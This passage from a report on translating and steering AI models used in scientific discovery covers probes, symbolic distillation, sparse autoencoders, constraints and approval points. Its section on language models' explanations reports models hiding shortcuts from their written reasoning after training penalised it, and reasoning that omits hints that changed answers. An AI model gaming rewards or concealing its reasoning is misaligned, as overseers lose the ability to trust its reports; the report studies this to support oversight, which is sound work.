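on some of the cases. The remaining cases show how well the fit works. The fitted readout is called a probe, and its output is a score and a list of weights $w$. The Columbia researchers used a small network in place of the linear formula when they looked for angles and velocities in their pendulum variables. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts this way in a program that had never seen a human game.

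A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished. That training does not depend on what the model does with the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows how much the two can differ in a network that counts the objects in an image. In the last layers, the network's internal values at the objects' positions reveal the count accurately, but replacing them with values from another image has little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count is hard to read from those positions, yet replacing the values there can change the answer.

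A probe, which tries to predict a human concept from a model's internal variables, can succeed even when the model doesn't represent that concept. Suppose a network predicts the period of a pendulum, and one of its latent variables equals the pendulum's length. The mass of the weight doesn't affect the period, so the network can make its predictions without it. But if the laboratory hung heavier weights on longer strings, with a correlation of 0.9 between mass and length, a regression of mass on that latent variable would reach an $R^2$ of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) confirmed the problem with artificial text, using internal representations that lacked a concept. The probe's accuracy was about 50%, the rate for guessing, when nothing else in the data was correlated with the concept, and it rose as the correlation was strengthened.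 The remedy is to test the probe on cases that break the correlation, such as light weights on long strings.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. Their probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in the deep ones, where they conclude that the network's representations become alien. This is possible, but layers close to the output may no longer carry information that isn't needed to choose a move, or may carry it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe, but on ordinary chess it scored 57% to 67%, while their simplest one scored 77% to 86%. A flexible probe should be able to find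 most of what a simple one finds, so it probably had too few examples to learn from.

If the probe is a large enough network, it could calculate the force of gravity from the planets' positions by itself, and its success would then be no evidence about the model under study. Internò and colleagues therefore argue for a linear probe with fixed weights, and accept that it will miss some strongly curved relationships. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest which parts of a network matter, and then changing those parts to test whether they do.

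### Symbolic distillation

Symbolic distillation needs only a trained network and some inputs to run it on, whereas regression needs a known quantity to look for. An equation-finding program such as PySR outputs a readable formula fitted to the network's behaviour.

Searching for one formula that describes a whole network seldom works, because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables. Miles Cranmer and colleagues, in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), got around this by using a network whose parts can be studied separately. A graph network treats each particle as a point and computes a "message" for each pair of particles. It then adds up the messages that reach a particle and predicts the particle's acceleration:

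$$m_{ij} = \phi_e(x_i, x_j), \qquad \hat a_i = \phi_v\Big(x_i,\; \sum_j m_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ describes particle $i$, and $\phi_e$ and $\phi_v$ are small neural networks. Forces add up in the same way, so a message can represent a force. A force between particles in a plane has two components, so if the researchers limit each message to two numbers, the messages have to carry the force, though possibly in a mixed form such as $F_x + F_y$ and $F_x - F_y$. The equation-finding program then needs a formula for only one pair of particles at a time.

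Cranmer and colleagues first tested this on simulated particles with known forces. They then applied it to simulated clumps of dark matter, called halos, where the network had to predict how dense the surroundings of each halo are from the properties of its neighbours. Their formula fitted better than an existing one that people had designed. The researchers also kept some unusually dense cases out of training:

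| | Average error on the training cases | Average error on the unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar cases but much more accurate on unfamiliar ones, which makes it the better scientific result. These differences also mean that the formula doesn't exactly describe what the network computes.

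Pablo Lemos, Cranmer and colleagues later used real data. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), they trained a graph network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. They built Newton's second and third laws of motion into it:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j F_{ij}, \qquad F_{ij} = -F_{ji}$$

The researchers also assumed that the laws are the same everywhere in space and in every direction. The network had to learn the force $F_{ij}$ and every mass $m_i$. Newton's third law makes the masses recoverable. If two bodies affect only each other, then $m_i a_i = -m_j a_j$, so the one that accelerates half as much has twice the mass. This gives only ratios, because doubling every mass and every force would leave the accelerations unchanged. When they ran PySR on the learned force, it returned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is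 proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$.

The orbit-predicting transformer had no such constraints, and PySR found no sensible law in it. So the success depended on giving the network places for a force and a mass, concepts that Newton had to work out himself. Training only had to fit them to the data. The structure people choose also limits what the method can find. For example, a message between two bodies couldn't represent a force that depends on three at once.

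An equation-finding program can also return a formula when the network doesn't follow one, as probably happened with the transformer. One safeguard is to run the program on several separate samples of the same network's output and check that the formulas agree.

### Rebuilding decisions from human quantities

Many networks classify things, and a researcher may only need to reproduce their classifications. Taylor Faucett, Jesse Thaler and Daniel Whiteson did this for particle physics in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (2020). High-energy particle collisions produce sprays of particles called jets. A network used images of where each jet's energy landed in a detector to separate jets that came from a W boson from ordinary ones. It did better than six standard quantities physicists use for this.

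The researchers wanted to know what the six quantities were missing. They started from a large library of formulas called energy flow polynomials, which combine the energies of a jet's particles with the angles between them. One of the simplest is

$$\sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z_j\, \theta_{ij}$$

where $z_i$ is particle $i$'s share of the energy and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between particles $i$ and $j$. It is large when the energy is widely spread.

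A quantity $g$ can be compared with the network's score $f$ by taking pairs of jets, each with one W jet and one ordinary jet, and checking whether $f$ and $g$ rank them in the same order. The fraction of pairs on which they agree is 1 if they always agree and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose the network gives two W jets scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two ordinary jets 0.5 and 0.2. If $g$ has the values 12, 7, 8 and 3 for the same jets, it agrees with the network on three of the four pairs and scores 0.75. The comparison uses order because a decision depends only on which jets fall above a cut-off. Cubing both the network's score and the cut-off would lead to the same decisions.

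The search collects the pairs on which the network and the current set of quantities give different results, then finds the quantity in the library that best matches the network on those pairs. It adds that quantity to the set, trains a small classifier on the enlarged set, and repeats. The final set performed as well as the network, and the quantity that raised its performance to that level belonged to a class with a clear physical meaning that specialists had overlooked.

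The method can fail if the library doesn't contain the right quantity. It will then select the nearest substitutes, and a long list of weak substitutes is a warning that something is missing. Even perfect agreement shows only that the human quantities lead to the same decisions as the network, since the network may compute them differently.

*PiCo* (2026) applies this idea, combined with regression, to large models trained on observations of the Earth. Nobody has measured most of the relevant physical quantities in real forests, so the researchers simulate forest scenes in which they know every value. They fit probes to the simulated scenes, then test how well the model's decisions can be made from the probes' readings alone. Any difference between the simulated forests and real ones carries over into the translation.

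### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All these methods start from a list of human quantities or operations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts outside any such list. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and is stronger than any person. It combines a neural network with a search that explores possible continuations and selects one.

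The researchers defined a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's internal numbers that is stronger along the continuation AlphaZero prefers than along ones it rejects:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \qquad \text{for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the internal numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred and rejected continuations. Among the directions that satisfy this condition, the method looks for one that uses as few of the numbers as possible. A list of zeros also satisfies the condition but is useless. The researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

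Most of the resulting directions were of no interest, so the researchers applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They compared this with training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only directions that were easier to reconstruct from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

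Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a three-stage test. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles covering three or four concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
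|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight results above zero and two below, the standard error across 13 concepts can't be less than about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors. This is still fairly good evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published figures suggest.

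It is less clear what the players learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that same square and later gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing solutions like this one, the players may have learned the concept or just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think experienced players are less prone to it. A control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers included that comparison when they taught the weaker program, but not when they taught people.

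The researchers also found it hard to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them. They could say that the concept in that puzzle had something to do with provoking weaknesses and improving the position of one's pieces, and that it was linked to the familiar idea of controlling space. So this method can pass on a skill without producing a description of the concept. That may be enough for a chess player, but a scientist who has to defend a result to colleagues needs more. The method also depends on a quick way to tell whether the student is right, which is available in chess but not in much of science.

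### Sparse autoencoders in biology models

A sparse autoencoder is another way to look for concepts without a list. It takes a model's internal numbers $h$ and rewrites them as a much longer list of features $f$, most of which are zero for any given input:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$. The first term penalises differences between the original numbers $h$ and their reconstruction $\hat h$, and the second favours using few features. This produces thousands of unnamed features. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that activate each one and suggests a label.

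Elana Simon and James Zou applied this to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, and published the results in *Nature Methods* in 2025. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 of the model's original units. They also had a language model describe each feature and use the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to proteins that weren't used to write it. The predictions typically correlated with the actual responses at about 0.7. One feature responded to a well-known sequence pattern in a protein, although their reference database didn't list the pattern for that protein. A second database did, which independently supports the feature's label.

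The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across all forms of life, gave a similar result in 2025. One of its features responds to viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. It also responds to the spacers in CRISPR arrays, which bacteria copy from viruses that have infected them. Both responses fit the idea that the feature represents viral origin, a familiar concept.

A medical example from January 2026 is closer to a new finding. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, a company that builds models for neurology, studied a model used to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA fragments from blood. They traced much of its performance to the lengths of the fragments, which had not been an established marker of the disease. A simple classifier based on fragment length also worked on a separate group of patients. Testing on a separate group is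 better than testing on held-out data from the original group, but differences in how blood samples are handled can change fragment lengths. Ruling that out would require samples from clinics with different procedures, as with the X-ray models.

In all these cases, people could describe the feature in words they already had. Features with no match are harder to judge, because they may be new concepts or accidents of the method. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model, with different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoder features don't consistently detect known concepts better than simple linear probes do. The main advantage of these features is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

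### Is the readable account true of the model?

The main objection to all this work is that a readable account may be a plausible story about a model that works differently. People who have searched thousands of features for one they recognise are especially likely to find such a story. The objection is serious, but it applies less to accounts that have survived certain tests.

An account of a machine concept should predict what happens when someone changes the model. If a direction in a network represents whirlpools in a fluid, then adding that direction should produce whirlpools in a simulation that had none. *Physics Steering* (2025) tested this on Walrus, a large model trained on many kinds of physical simulation. The researchers compared the model's internal numbers for simulations with and without a physical feature, and used the difference as the concept's direction. By adding or subtracting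 it, they could make the feature appear or disappear in the model's predictions. This shows that the direction can influence the predictions, but not that the model normally relies on it, since a large enough change can put a network into states it would never reach by itself.

Removing a concept tests reliance more directly. If $w$ is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

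removes everything the probe could read. In work that Belinkov reviews, researchers repeated this until no linear probe could find a grammatical property in a language model, and then measured how much worse the model performed. The properties that probes had read most easily were not always the ones that mattered most. This test also has a weakness. If length and mass are correlated in the data, removing "mass" removes part of length too, and the model gets worse for a reason that has nothing to do with mass. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) raises a related problem for sparse autoencoders: even when a direction does affect a model's behaviour, the features closest to it are not necessarily the ones responsible.

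Researchers can also retrain the model from different random starts and see whether the same account fits. An account that holds for only one start in ten describes that network and probably not the subject it was trained on. Networks can label the same variables differently, so it is better to test whether one network's variables can be calculated from another's than whether they look alike. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) compared networks trained on measurements of atomic nuclei with networks trained on the output of a physicists' theory. In both cases, the networks' internal numbers for the neutron count formed a helix. Because people know what is in the theory, they can work out what the helix means there, then test whether it means the same in the network trained on measurements.

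Finally, researchers can measure how much is lost in translation. If $f$ is the model and $g$ the readable account, a common measure is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average output. It equals 1 if the account reproduces the model exactly. This measures faithfulness to the model, which is different from accuracy about the world. The dark-matter formula was more accurate than the network on unusual halos precisely because it did not behave like the network there. Someone who wanted a law should prefer the formula. Someone who had to decide whether to trust the network on such halos would have been misled by it.

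A readable account can match a machine's model closely and still omit the most interesting part. For example, an account that left out the small effect of Jupiter's mass on the length of its year would reproduce an accurate model of the planets almost perfectly, but it would lose the only sign that a planet's mass matters. The leftover error is therefore worth checking for a pattern before treating it as noise.

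### What language models write about their own reasoning

Discovery systems built on language models may still need their concepts translated, even though they produce explanations in ordinary language. These explanations come from the same process as the rest of the model's text, and they don't have to describe the calculation that led to the answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

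The model's explanation was correct arithmetic that anyone could use to get 95, and was wrong only as a description of what the model did. This often matters little for a scientific result. If an agent outputs the claim that a force falls with the cube of distance, people can test it without knowing how the agent arrived at it. An unfaithful explanation does more harm when overseers rely on it to learn what the system did, such as which data it used or why it rejected an alternative.

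The reasoning a model writes before its answer is better evidence of how it reached that answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use the reasoning to work out the answer, but it is still incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

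Training can make a system's explanations less faithful to the concepts it uses. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by this reasoning would have thought it was going well. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same could happen in research if developers rewarded agents for explanations that sound familiar to scientists. The agents might learn to write in standard terms while still relying on other concepts.

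Overseers may also have less reasoning to read in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

An overseer can test a written explanation like any other proposed translation. One way is to give the explanation alone to another person or model and ask them to predict what the system will conclude in new cases, as Simon and Zou did with their protein features. Another is to change a factor described as decisive in the explanation. If an agent writes that it chose a material for its density, changing only the density in its data should change its choice. If the choice stays the same, density was probably not the reason.

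## Steering what a system studies and the variables it uses

Translation begins only after a system has chosen its variables. Overseers can also act earlier by restricting the variables and formulas the system may use and by choosing the questions it works on.

### Hard and soft constraints

Most constraints come from things scientists already know about a subject:

- Units. A program can refuse to add a length to a speed.
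- Conservation laws. The network that relearned gravity from the solar system had to make the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, which keeps total momentum fixed.
- Smoothness. A physical quantity should seldom jump between one video frame and the next.
- Known limits. A formula for the kinetic energy of a very fast object should reduce to $\tfrac12 mv^2$ at low speeds.

A hard constraint removes every formula that breaks the rule, while a soft one only makes such formulas score worse. Let $L(f)$ be the error of formula $f$, and let $\phi(f)$ be zero if $f$ obeys the rule and positive if it doesn't. The two versions are

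$$\min_f L(f)\ \text{ subject to }\ \phi(f)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f\; L(f)+\lambda\,\phi(f)$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of breaking the rule. Suppose one formula has an error of 0.2 but breaks the rule, with $\phi = 1$, and another has an error of 0.5 and obeys it. The hard constraint selects the second formula. The soft one selects the first if $\lambda$ is 0.1 (0.3 against 0.5) and the second if $\lambda$ is 1 (1.2 against 0.5).

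Medina, Gangan and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints*, added soft constraints to PySR, the evolutionary equation finder. They avoided hard constraints because finding any formula that satisfies a strict rule can be as difficult as finding the right formula. An evolutionary search also improves its formulas piece by piece, and a useful intermediate formula may break the rule.

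They tested four rules on Newton's law of gravity, giving the program ten data points and only 20 rounds of evolution, since with more rounds it would always succeed. Requiring the force to become infinite at zero distance raised the rate at which the program found the law by about 10%. The other three rules, which required the force to be positive, to change in only one direction with distance, and to level off far away, each lowered the rate. All four rules are true of gravity, so even a true constraint can slow a search down. This is probably because the program can satisfy the rule about infinite force with the term $1/r$, which is part of the right answer, but can satisfy the others with many formulas unrelated to gravity.

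To find a formula for the distance between two points, a program needed 139 data points with a rule that swapping the two points must not change the answer, and 213 without it. With a little noise it needed 59 with the rule and 71 without, and with more noise it failed either way. Neither difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.061$ and $0.443$), so Medina and colleagues overstate their results when they write that they "confirmed" the benefits of constraints. They also found it better to apply the penalties for breaking constraints early in the search and then remove them.

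The same program suggests which measurement to make next. It finds the conditions where predictions differ most among the formulas on its Pareto front, which are those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. It needed less data than AI Feynman on eight of 12 known equations, although AI Feynman's figures were available only to the nearest power of ten. In a real experiment on the growth of *Shewanella* bacteria, the researchers first tried 11 concentrations of lactate, a nutrient, between 0 and 100 millimolar. The formulas' predictions differed most below 20 millimolar, so the next 11 experiments covered that range. An overseer can read the competing formulas and see why the program suggests a particular measurement.

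### Training a network to find smoother variables

A network that learns from video has no formulas to constrain, so any constraint has to apply to its latent variables. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, returned to the nine systems in the Columbia pendulum study, on which Lipson had also worked. They asked what the variables that scientists choose have in common, and settled on three properties:

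1. They describe the system accurately.
2. They obey simple equations.
3. They change smoothly over time, except perhaps at isolated moments.

None of these mentions angles or energies, so the method can run on a system that nobody understands. Each property corresponds to one part of the network, which Zhang and colleagues call TIDE. An autoencoder has to rebuild the video frames from the variables. A small three-layer network has to predict the next values of the variables from the current ones. A penalty then discourages jumps. In simplified form, training minimises

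$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{predict}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \text{average of } \sum_{d=1}^{4} 5^d\,\big|\Delta^d z\big|$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the change in a variable from one observation to the next, $\Delta^2 z$ is the change in that change, and so on up to $\Delta^4 z$. The network first rescales each variable to run from 0 to 1 so that it can't reduce the penalty by shrinking all the values.

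If a variable takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its first differences are all 0.1 and all higher-order differences are zero. If the middle value is 0.9 instead, the fourth difference is 4.2, which the formula multiplies by 625, so a single jump adds a very large penalty.

As before, the researchers first estimated how many variables each system needs, then trained a second network with that many. The table compares TIDE with the original Columbia method on the four systems that have standard human variables and known dimensions. "Shared information" measures how much the learned variables reveal about the human ones. "Formula error" is the error of the best formula PySR found for calculating the learned variables from the human ones.

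| System (true dimension) | Estimated dimension: TIDE | Columbia | Shared information: TIDE | Columbia | Formula error: TIDE | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular motion (2) | 2.13 | 2.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| Single pendulum (2) | 2.17 | 2.15 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.006 | 0.34 |
| Double pendulum (4) | 4.02 | 3.52 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.007 | 0.26 |
| Elastic pendulum (6) | 6.00 | 4.46 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 0.012 | 0.20 |

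For the double and elastic pendulums, the difference in shared information is smaller than the variation between training runs. The formula error is the strongest result. PySR could express TIDE's variables in terms of angles and velocities, but it found no formula that captured the unconstrained variables.

The formulas are complicated, however. To calculate one of the two variables for the single pendulum, a person would add multiples of the angular velocity and of the angle's sine and cosine to a constant, square the total, take about a quarter of the result and subtract the sine of the angle. No physicist would choose this variable, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the constraint made the translation possible without making the variable familiar. They also needed the known angles and velocities to find the translation. The lava lamp and the fire have no such quantities, so nobody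 can yet tell whether the smoother variables are any easier to understand.

TIDE estimated 3.6 variables for the air dancer, 5.0 for the lava lamp and 8.0 for the fire, compared with the 8, 8 and 24 that Columbia Engineering had announced. Smoothness explains little of this difference, because the older method gave 4.3, 5.1 and 10.4 when Zhang and colleagues reran it with a 64-number code. The number of variables found for the fire evidently depends a good deal on how it is measured.

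The constraint also distorted the double pendulum's arms and blurred the flames in the rebuilt images, though Zhang and colleagues think better settings could reduce these problems.

### What a constraint can exclude

A constraint that keeps findings readable can also rule out a concept that scientists need. When a ball bounces, its velocity reverses almost instantly. The smoothness penalty is large for that jump, so it pushes a network away from velocity, one of the most useful variables in mechanics. It would also push a network away from an unfamiliar variable that switches on and off, and researchers wouldn't notice that the variable was missing.

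The history of physics has a sharper example. In 1900 physicists wanted a formula for how the energy of the light inside a hot oven is spread over frequencies. The quantities they thought relevant were the frequency $\nu$, the speed of light $c$ and the temperature, expressed as an energy $kT$. Only one combination of these has the right units:

$$u = a\,\frac{\nu^2\,kT}{c^3}$$

where $a$ is a plain number. A program with a hard constraint on units and only these three quantities would have had to return this formula. It works at low frequencies, but at high ones it predicts energy without limit. Max Planck matched the measurements by introducing a new constant $h$ with units of its own:

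$$u = \frac{8\pi h\nu^3}{c^3}\cdot\frac{1}{e^{h\nu/kT}-1}$$

His formula satisfies the rule about units, but the closed list of quantities would have excluded it. A program that enforces units should therefore also be allowed to propose new constants.

A constraint can lead to a new concept. In the 1920s some radioactive decays seemed to lose energy, and Niels Bohr considered giving up conservation of energy to explain them. Wolfgang Pauli kept the law and in 1930 proposed that an unseen particle carried the missing energy away. Experimenters detected the particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

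An overseer can measure how much a constraint reduces a system's accuracy by training the system with and without the constraint and comparing the errors on held-out data. If the unconstrained version does much better, the overseer can look for a missing variable in the cases where it does better. If the two do equally well, the constrained version is easier to read and no less accurate on those data, though it might still fail under new conditions.

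### Choosing questions that people are unlikely to ask

The "alien space of science" method, described earlier, steers what a system studies rather than the variables it uses. Artiles and colleagues found 273 recurring ideas in papers on language models and ranked every possible set of three. An average paper contains between three and four of these ideas.

The coherence model predicts each idea in a set $S$ from the ones before it, and the score is the average log probability:

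$$C(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t}\log p\,(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The program split each author's past ideas into two parts and trained the availability model to match parts from the same author. The model can then measure how close a new set of ideas is to the work of each of 39,791 authors. The availability score is the median closeness among the best-matching authors. Using the median keeps one prolific generalist from making a combination seem familiar to a whole community. Unavailability is the negative of this score.

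The program expresses both scores as z-scores, meaning the number of standard deviations above the average candidate. The final score is

$$F = (1-\beta)\,z_C + \beta\,z_U$$

where $z_C$ is coherence, $z_U$ is unavailability, and a person chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The following two candidates are invented:

| | $z_C$ | $z_U$ | $F$ at $\beta = 0.2$ | $F$ at $\beta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
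| Candidate 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.20 |

The plausible but familiar candidate scores higher at $\beta = 0.2$, the two tie at $\beta = 1/3$, and the stranger one scores higher at $\beta = 0.7$. An overseer can therefore control how far the system moves from what researchers already do by changing a single number, without understanding either model.

To test whether the scores predict real research, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 ideas and 1,143,135 sets of three. They counted how many sets from 2025 papers appeared among the top 10,000. A set is strictly new if its three ideas had never occurred together in an earlier paper.

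| $\beta$ | 2025 sets found (of 2,424) | Compared with chance | Strictly new sets found (of 1,411) | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.35 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.24 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best-known figure, 35.9 times chance, comes from $\beta = 0$, where the method ignores unavailability. A moderate preference for unfamiliar sets helps to find new ones. But the system uses $\beta = 0.7$ to generate its own ideas, and at 0.6 the predictions are already only slightly better than chance. This is partly unavoidable, because ideas that nobody is likely to have will seldom appear in print within a year. But bad ideas would also fail the test, so it can't show that the strangest suggestions are good. Artiles and colleagues call the test an early proxy for one that would take years.

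The researchers also measured the quality and variety of the system's ideas. Ten paid raters gave them an average of 4.03, the same as ideas from Claude Opus 4.7. Random combinations scored 3.75, which suggests that the language model that wrote up all the ideas could make nearly anything sound reasonable. The system's 300 ideas were as varied as 225 completely different ones. Claude's 300 were as varied as 57 when it produced them one at a time, and as varied as 198 when it could see its whole list. So showing a model what it has already proposed gives much of the same gain in variety. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

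A system can drift away from a good starting question. An automated pipeline turned ten of Claude's ideas into experiments and reports. Only two of the ideas were about interpretability, a fashionable topic, but eight of the finished reports were about it. None of the ten ideas from the alien method drifted this way. An overseer who approves a topic should check whether the final report is still about that topic.

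The method also can't distinguish a combination nobody has thought of from one researchers avoid because it is dangerous. Artiles and colleagues recommend screening proposals before release and doing a separate safety analysis for any field with possible military or criminal uses. Because the method only recombines ideas from existing papers, it also can't produce a new basic concept.

Jamshid Sourati and James Evans developed the approach that this method adapts. They represented a field as a network that joins researchers to the concepts they have written about, and simulated random walks through it. If the walks often connect two concepts, some researcher could easily combine them. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that following the distribution of human expertise improved predictions of future discoveries by up to 400%, especially where the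 literature was sparse. A system can instead avoid that distribution to produce hypotheses that people are unlikely to reach by themselves. Only the predictions are easy to score, because a later publication can confirm that people made the discovery.

Recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that unfamiliar ideas are neglected opportunities. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six language models and compared them with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. In blinded expert review, proposals whose ideas appeared in none of the human papers scored lowest. This doesn't refute the alien method, because the models had not been told to combine coherence with unavailability, but it does show that distance from human work is by itself a poor sign of quality. Experts also tend to prefer ideas close to their own, which may have lowered these proposals'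 scores.

### Approval points, budgets and stopping rules

One of three fairly simple ways a person can steer a running system is to set approval points, where the system has to wait for permission. They are best placed before actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as synthesising a compound, and before changes to how the system's results are tested, such as opening the held-out data or replacing the measure of success.

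Approval points are useful only if the reviewer has time to consider each request. If a group of agents makes 300 requests a day and each takes five minutes to consider, the reviewer has 25 hours of work every day and will soon start approving requests unread. It is more practical to approve a plan for a whole batch of experiments, with limits on materials and cost, and to require a new decision only before the system exceeds those limits. The unaudited rounds of the Agon project suggest that the system shouldn't control the approval points.

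A budget limits money, time or the number of attempts. Limiting attempts also reduces the score inflation that comes from reporting the best of many runs. Dividing the budget by topic can keep a system from spending everything on the topic that looks best early on. For example, a laboratory might reserve a tenth of its experiments for topics that the system ranks low.

Stopping rules can keep a system from ending a study as soon as a result looks good. If no effect exists, a single test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A system that tests after every batch of data and stops at the first significant result gives one about 14% of the time over five equal batches, and 19% over ten. Fixing the number of tests in advance and using a stricter threshold for each one corrects this. With five tests, a threshold of about 1.6% brings the overall rate back to 5%.

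The other mistake is to continue when further experiments can reveal little. A system that calculates expected information gain can stop when the gain no longer justifies the cost. But that calculation covers only the hypotheses on its list, so the system also needs a rule for pausing when the results fit none of them. An unfamiliar phenomenon is most likely to appear then, so a person should see the data before the system explains it away.

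### Displays for many machine-written studies

These controls apply to one project at a time, but a system that writes papers continuously also needs someone to watch its overall output. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) ran for more than 417 hours from 12 February 2026 and wrote over 166 papers, about one every two and a half hours. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) built a set of displays for surveying such a collection and tried it on the first 103 FARS papers.

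AIMC has seven views. One shows the spread of review scores. Three show which weaknesses occur together, which are more common in low-scoring papers, and how their frequency changes over time. The others track research themes, compare fields, and plot each paper's novelty against its review score. A researcher might start with the scores, look for a recurring weakness such as weak baselines, check whether it is becoming less common, and then choose papers to read in full.

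The displays are only as reliable as their underlying numbers, most of which came from an AI reviewer. It scored about three-quarters of the papers between 5 and 6, so the ranking of those papers depends on small differences in score. Pal and Mueller report that weak comparisons and missing statistical tests were more common in low-scoring papers. However, the same reviewer wrote the criticisms and assigned the scores, so this pattern may reflect the reviewer more than the papers.

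The novelty measure is cruder still. For a paper with $K$ keywords, where keyword $k$ appears in $n_k$ of the papers, it amounts to

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_k}$$

A paper whose three keywords appear in 1, 2 and 50 papers scores 0.51, while one whose keywords each appear in 10 papers scores 0.10. Unusual wording therefore counts as novelty. A paper that described a non-standard variable in familiar terms would score low, and the display would steer readers away from it.

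Domain experts have not yet formally evaluated AIMC, so there is no evidence that it helps people find errors or good ideas faster. Pal and Mueller acknowledge this and present the displays as a way to decide what to read, though experts still have to do the reading. A laboratory using AIMC could test it by also reading a random sample of the papers that the displays rank low.

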